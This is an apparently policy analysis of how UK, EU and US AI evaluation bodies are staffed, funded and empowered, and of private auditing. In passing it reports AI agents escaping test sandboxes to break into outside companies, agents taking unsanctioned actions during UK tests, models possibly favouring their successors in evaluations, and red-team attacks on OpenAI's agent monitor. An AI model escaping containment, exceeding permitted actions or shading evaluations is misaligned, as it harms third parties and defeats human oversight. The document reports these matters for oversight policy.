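AI systems might help when hiring is slow, because they need no security interview and can start the same day. They are already good at research with a clear measure of success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents at Anthropic try to reduce ten measurable faults, such as deception and flattery, in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

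An evaluation body has plenty of similar work that AI agents could do, such as rerunning a test with hundreds of different prompts, searching transcripts for signs of cheating, or trying many ways around a safeguard. In a crisis, a few experts using these agents could probably do the work of a much larger team, as long as somebody had already defined what counted as success.

Choosing what to investigate is harder for AI models. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety proposals. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Random guessing would score at least 60% on that many pairs about one time in 25, so even the best result is weak evidence of good judgement.

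Running an emergency response differs from picking research proposals, but it also requires early decisions about which danger to examine and which result to believe. The evidence so far supports leaving those decisions to people and giving AI systems the repetitive work, though models may do better when they can test an idea before judging it.

Public bodies would also depend on the companies they are supposed to check, because those companies make the best tools. A model might overlook faults it shares with a newer version of itself, or rate that version too favorably, without anyone at the company intending it. Sending secret test results to a company's servers could reveal what the government knows. The company can also withdraw the tool. An evaluation body that relied on Fable 5 would have lost it for nearly three weeks during the June shutdown.

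Using one company's model to check another's reduces the risk of favouritism. A body could also run an open model on its own computers, which would keep its results secret and prevent anyone else from switching the model off, though the best open models are some months behind. Either way, people would have to check a sample of the model's work by hand. Offshore drilling inspectors had much the same problem when they relied on oil company staff to explain the equipment, and getting explanations faster would not have made them more independent.

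### What can be added late

A government can buy ordinary computing time and AI tools within days. If it already has flexible contracts, it can bring in contractors within weeks to run more attempts at a test or read more transcripts under the direction of existing staff. It can also ask university researchers to examine a public model without giving them access to secrets.

Agencies have to arrange clearances, agreements with employers and joint training before an emergency begins. By then they also need officials who can tell a good AI researcher from a bad one, since many agencies' hiring managers cannot, and some good independent researchers lack the advanced degrees that managers look for. Even a cleared recruit normally waits a few weeks for a building pass, a computer and access to files, unless the agency has prepared them in advance.

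Most importantly, an agency needs some experts of its own before it can use anyone else's. US rules require agencies that give contractors sensitive work to have employees who can assess it and propose alternatives. Agencies also need such employees for practical reasons, because fifty borrowed specialists could produce a great deal of analysis in a week, and someone in government would have to understand it well enough to advise a minister or president.

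## Does more money help without legal powers, access and independence?

An evaluation body can test only the models it receives, and its findings matter only if somebody acts on them. Transformer argued in July 2026 that even British levels of funding might not give the American centre the authority to do its job, because no federal agency or AI company is legally required to listen to it. IFP, however, considers lack of money the main problem.

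The two positions are compatible. IFP estimated the cost of testing models, and largely assumed that developers would provide them and that officials would use the results. Suppose a test prevents harm only if the body gets the model, finds the danger and persuades somebody to act. If the chances of these steps succeeding are 50%, 80% and 30% (invented figures), the test prevents harm 12% of the time. Hiring enough staff to find every danger would raise this to 15%, while doubling the chance that somebody acts would raise it to 24%. Hiring more testers helps most when finding the danger is the step least likely to succeed.

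### Three bodies with different weaknesses

| Body | Staff | Access to models | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | More than 100 technical staff | Voluntary | None |
| EU AI Office | 71 in its two enforcement units | Can demand it | Can fine companies and withdraw models |
| CAISSI | A few dozen (estimate) | Voluntary | None |

UK AISI's skilled staff have achieved a lot without legal powers, since developers let them test both Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6.2 Astra. The institute also has close links with the rest of government. Its interim director, who took over in September 2025, is a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, according to Transformer. But neither its staff nor its government links helped when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1.

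Despite its small size, the American centre had enough access to test the leading models of 2026. Most of its problems that year came from senior officials, who stopped it from publishing and made the largest decisions with little regard for its results.

### What the EU has done with its powers

Since 2 August 2026 the EU AI Office has had three powers over the developers of general-purpose models, which Christoph explains are meant to escalate. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Office can demand technical documents and other compliance records. If these are not enough, or if its scientific panel warns of a serious risk, the Office can evaluate the model under Article 92, with access to the source code if necessary, and appoint outside experts to help. Under Article 93 it can order a company to reduce a risk or, in extreme cases, to withdraw the model from the market.

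The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, 3% would be more than €9 billion. Article 101 of the Act sets the same 3% limit for companies that refuse to provide documents or access, not the 1% that Christoph gives, so a developer can't reduce its maximum fine by hiding evidence.

The Commission alone enforces these rules, as Marcelin (2026) explains in *Enforcement of the AI Act*. It therefore does not have to rely on national authorities, many of which were late. By March 2026, the Commission's list of national contact points for the Act covered only eight of the 27 member states.

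The Office's first large challenge came from AI agents that escaped during testing. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated hacking test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reported that Claude had broken into three organisations. A faulty set-up at Anthropic's testing partner, Irregular, had left Claude connected to the real internet, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

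On 9 October the Commission convened its scientific panel. On the panel's advice, the AI Office sent Anthropic and OpenAI two requests each, asking about their security, their use of outside evaluators and how they monitor the use of their models, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The Commission had their replies on 24 November. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission had not fined either company, and its spokesperson would confirm only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies.

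The Office got answers to questions that companies could have refused to answer if UK AISI or CAISSI had asked them. But any formal proceedings will start at least five months after OpenAI's disclosure, which is far too slow for a capability crisis. Staff shortages may explain some of the delay, though the companies also took several weeks to reply.

More staff would not settle the main legal question either, which is whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts some research and testing before release, and some lawyers think the exemption applies here. According to Punto Informatico, a Commission official said that the Office would not apply the rules to testing itself, but that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The companies could challenge this reading in court. A developer might also avoid the Office's powers by not offering a model in Europe,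 so the Act may not guarantee the Office access to a model like Mythos 5.1.

The EU's experience with the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms, suggests that the Office's fines will be slow to come. The Act's duties for the largest platforms began in August 2023. The Commission opened proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, within months but did not fine it until December 2025. Christoph argues that other platforms took the law more seriously as soon as they saw the Commission using its powers. If AI developers react the same way, the Office could influence them long before it fines anyone.

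Enforcement also depends on politics. President Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws against American companies, and formal proceedings could worsen that dispute. Schwab and colleagues cite the analyst Anton Leicht, who considers European enforcement against frontier developers politically fragile. A bigger staff would not protect the Office if European leaders decided to avoid a trade conflict.

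### What METR saw and what it could publish

METR has skilled staff and plenty of money but no legal powers. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, it examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's evaluators saw scores for unreleased models, data on computing and training efficiency, and internal staff surveys, and held about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive, and the interviews excluded some topics.

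The depth of METR's access affected its conclusions. One of its questions was whether a shortage of data, computing power or new ideas would soon slow Anthropic down. METR's understanding changed several times as it received more detailed information, so it might have reached a different answer in a shallower review. It found no major obstacle in the next 12 months, but was not confident in this assessment.

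METR then gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and the company could remove any non-public information from it. METR could publish its overall conclusions and say whether they depended on the removed material. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, from uncutnews.ch, reproduces METR's statement on the redactions in German. In it, METR acknowledged that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, which readers cannot weigh for themselves.

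Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the redacted details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. This is a much weaker reason for withholding the details from a public body that would keep them confidential, but CAISSI has no legal right to demand the full report. Congress could subpoena it, as thezvi recommends.

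Redactions had mattered less in earlier reviews. In October 2025 METR (2025) judged that Anthropic's redactions to a risk report were justified on balance. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies removed almost nothing important to its conclusions. The November review concerned what makes research faster, which competitors would like to know. Companies may be least willing to share such information voluntarily, though three reviews are too few to establish a pattern.

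METR could still contradict Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample. In November, METR concluded that the public version of the August report understated how fast progress was accelerating, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. METR could publish these criticisms without legal powers, but it needed Anthropic's permission to see the evidence behind them.

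With good access, even a small team can find problems. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. At IFP's rate of $350,000 per person per year, their time would cost about $40,000. A government body with hundreds of staff but no access to the system could hardly have done the same.

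### Who pays, and what the money does to independence

Yearly appropriations make an evaluation body independent of the companies but not of politicians. The halt to CAISI's publications in 2026 had a precedent at its parent agency, NIST. At a two-day NIST exercise in October 2024, researchers attacked AI systems, including Meta's Llama, and found 139 new ways to make them misbehave. NIST finished a report near the end of the Biden administration, according to MPost's *NIST's Unpublished AI Risk Study Remains Shelved Amid Administrative Change* (2025). After Trump took office, NIST held it back, along with other AI documents, because they might conflict with the new administration's policies. NIST had already paid for the research, so a bigger budget would not have got it published.

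Some regulators charge the companies they oversee. The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, recovers most of its budget this way. Operators pay more than $5 million a year for each operating reactor, and companies also pay by the hour for reviews and inspections. An operator cannot switch to another regulator or withhold its fee after an unwelcome finding. Congress still decides how much the NRC may spend, so the fees save taxpayers money but don't free the agency from politics.

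A similar charge could support the American AI centre. If five frontier developers split IFP's $84 million equally, each would pay about $17 million a year, a small sum for companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars training a single model.

Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for reviews. In return, the agency agreed to meet deadlines, and it negotiates new goals with the industry every five years. The FDA hired more reviewers, and the median time to approve a standard new drug fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001, according to a 2002 report by Congress's audit office.

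The evidence on safety is mixed. The same report found that the share of new drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons rose only from about 3.1% to 3.5%, a difference that could easily be chance. Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2008 that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. The FDA disputed their data, and the researchers corrected some errors but stood by their main conclusion. Estimates published the same year by Tomas Philipson and colleagues suggest that the fees did more good than harm, since faster approval saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while at most 56,000 were lost to drugs later withdrawn.

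The deadlines are a greater concern for AI than the fees. Patients can die waiting for a delayed cancer drug, whereas a delayed AI model usually loses its developer sales, so there is less reason to hurry the reviewers. Until 2002, the FDA also could not spend the fees on monitoring drugs after approval. An AI fee with the same restriction would pay for tests before release and leave monitoring short of money.

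Philanthropy has recently provided more money than Congress. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026, seven times the American centre's yearly appropriation, although donors may spread the payments over several years. METR takes no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers. UK AISI is among its supporters, and a contract with the EU AI Office provides a small part of its income.

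Donors can act quickly, but an organisation may depend on very few of them. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists about $34.6 million from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving since March 2025, including one grant of $22.7 million in October 2026. Coefficient Giving is also the main funder of Transformer, which has criticised the weakness of the American centre. Two sources that seem independent of each other may therefore share a funder, though this doesn't mean that either organisation's work is wrong.

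Gifts in kind are harder to judge. Anthropic's criteria require outside evaluators to be independent of the developer, for example by not holding its shares or taking its funding, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. METR accepts a significant amount of free model use from the companies it evaluates. It needs some of this to run the models it is testing, but also uses it for its own research and engineering.

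Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab has a similar offer of AI credits, which pay for the use of commercial models. The lab could come to rely on them and then hesitate to criticise whoever provides them. It could protect itself by publishing the credits' market value and budgeting enough to buy the same service elsewhere.

### Leaving the work to private auditors

Governments could also leave most of the testing to private organisations. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes that the government authorise several private bodies to certify frontier developers. Joining would be voluntary, but developers that met a certifier's standards would gain protection from lawsuits over harm that users cause by misusing their models. The certifiers would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking.

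Ball argues that a single government regulator would adapt too slowly. Under Ball's proposal, certifiers would examine a company's whole approach to safety rather than one model at a time, because companies update their models almost every week. This fits the evidence that AI tests go out of date quickly. The weakness is that a developer could choose a lenient certifier. Ball includes safeguards to stop certifiers from lowering their standards to attract developers. These would have to work well, because victims of misuse would lose some of their right to sue.

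An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that the accuracy of an audit depends heavily on who chooses and pays the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan reported in 2013 that private auditors hired by factories routinely recorded pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited then reduced their pollution.

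Under the White House accord of September 2026, the companies that signed hire their own auditors. The signatories are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. The accord is voluntary, and by November the administration had not announced how it would check compliance, as ABC News noted.

Since October, Anthropic has given six METR employees company laptops, office space and about the same access as its risk assessors, on terms Anthropic set out, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or details of model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public. McCandlish has said the November review was separate from this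 arrangement, so its heavy redactions don't show how well the new terms will work.

SecureBio, a non-profit that is reviewing Anthropic's claims about chemical and biological weapons, needs the company's approval to publish. Reuters also reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, though Anthropic later became more open in the talks.

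Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the examiners who work permanently inside large banks. The access is similar, but a bank cannot choose its examiners or decide which of its secrets they may report to the government. METR takes no fee, so it has less reason than the Gujarat auditors to please the company it examines, but it still depends on Anthropic for access.

The draft Great American AI Act would have the American centre license and oversee private auditors. Frontier developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. Licensing would probably take fewer staff than testing every model, but they would need to be just as skilled because they would have to recognise a bad audit, much as the FAA needed to know enough about the 737 MAX to judge Boeing's own certification work.

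### Objections to larger public bodies

A larger testing programme could make people feel safer than they are. If UK AISI tests a model and reports nothing alarming, ministers may take this as approval, even though the test covered only a few dangers. METR argued in January 2025 that testing before release is not enough, because a model can be dangerous while its developer is using it internally. The escapes of 2026 support this argument. Public bodies can reduce these risks by publishing the limits of each test, as UK AISI did for Zero Energy, and by examining models during development.

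Political control is a more serious objection in the United States, where it has already happened. If officials altered or suppressed a larger centre's findings, they would do more harm because more people would rely on it. The AI Security and Innovation Act, Obernolte's bill to establish the centre in law, would make the centre harder to abolish and commission a study of moving it out of NIST. The bill would protect the centre's reports only if it also limited officials' power to withhold them. Foreign bodies provide another check. If UK AISI has access to the model, it can publish results that the US government would prefer to withhold.

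Other critics worry about control by the industry. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of using fear to win rules that would favour the company. Albergotti (2025) disagreed in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judging that the company's leaders sincerely believe in the danger. But sincere people can support rules that hurt their competitors. Compulsory audits, for example, would take a larger share of a small company's budget than of a large one's. Governments can limit this effect by applying such duties only to frontier developers, or by testing smaller companies' models at public expense.

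A central body may also concentrate on the wrong threat, as British planners did with influenza, or look only where it is allowed to, as the inspectors in Iraq did before 1991. Ball's competing certifiers might spread the effort more widely, but they could also all test for whatever is cheapest to measure. If British, American and European bodies each chose their own tests, there would be some variety, as long as all three had access to the models.

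Testing can cause harm. UK AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by AI agents across ten test runs, according to Schwab and colleagues. Private evaluators have security problems too. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to public AI models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Each additional evaluator with access to secret models gives thieves another target, which is a good reason to spend part of any new budget on security.

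### Which constraint matters most for each body

UK AISI mainly lacks guaranteed access to models. Its extra £120 million can pay for more thorough tests of the models it receives, but it can't test a model that a developer withholds. A legal right to test would help with companies that want to sell in Britain. Some might respond by releasing their newest models there later, so the government would have to decide how much delay it would accept.

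The EU AI Office mainly lacks staff. It can already demand documents and access, but its safety unit is small, and two formal investigations would take up some of the unit's time. More money would help if the Office could also offer better pay and hire from outside the EU. Until then, it can buy some of the expertise it needs, as it does from METR.

CAISSI lacks both authority and money. Congress could provide the authority at almost no cost by requiring developers to give the centre access, specifying which officials must receive its results, and requiring the centre to publish whatever is not secret. These changes would make later funding more useful. But Congress should fund more staff without waiting for them, because an expert team takes months to hire, while a new law can take effect in a day. IFP's limited version of the centre, at $26 million a year, would be a reasonable start.
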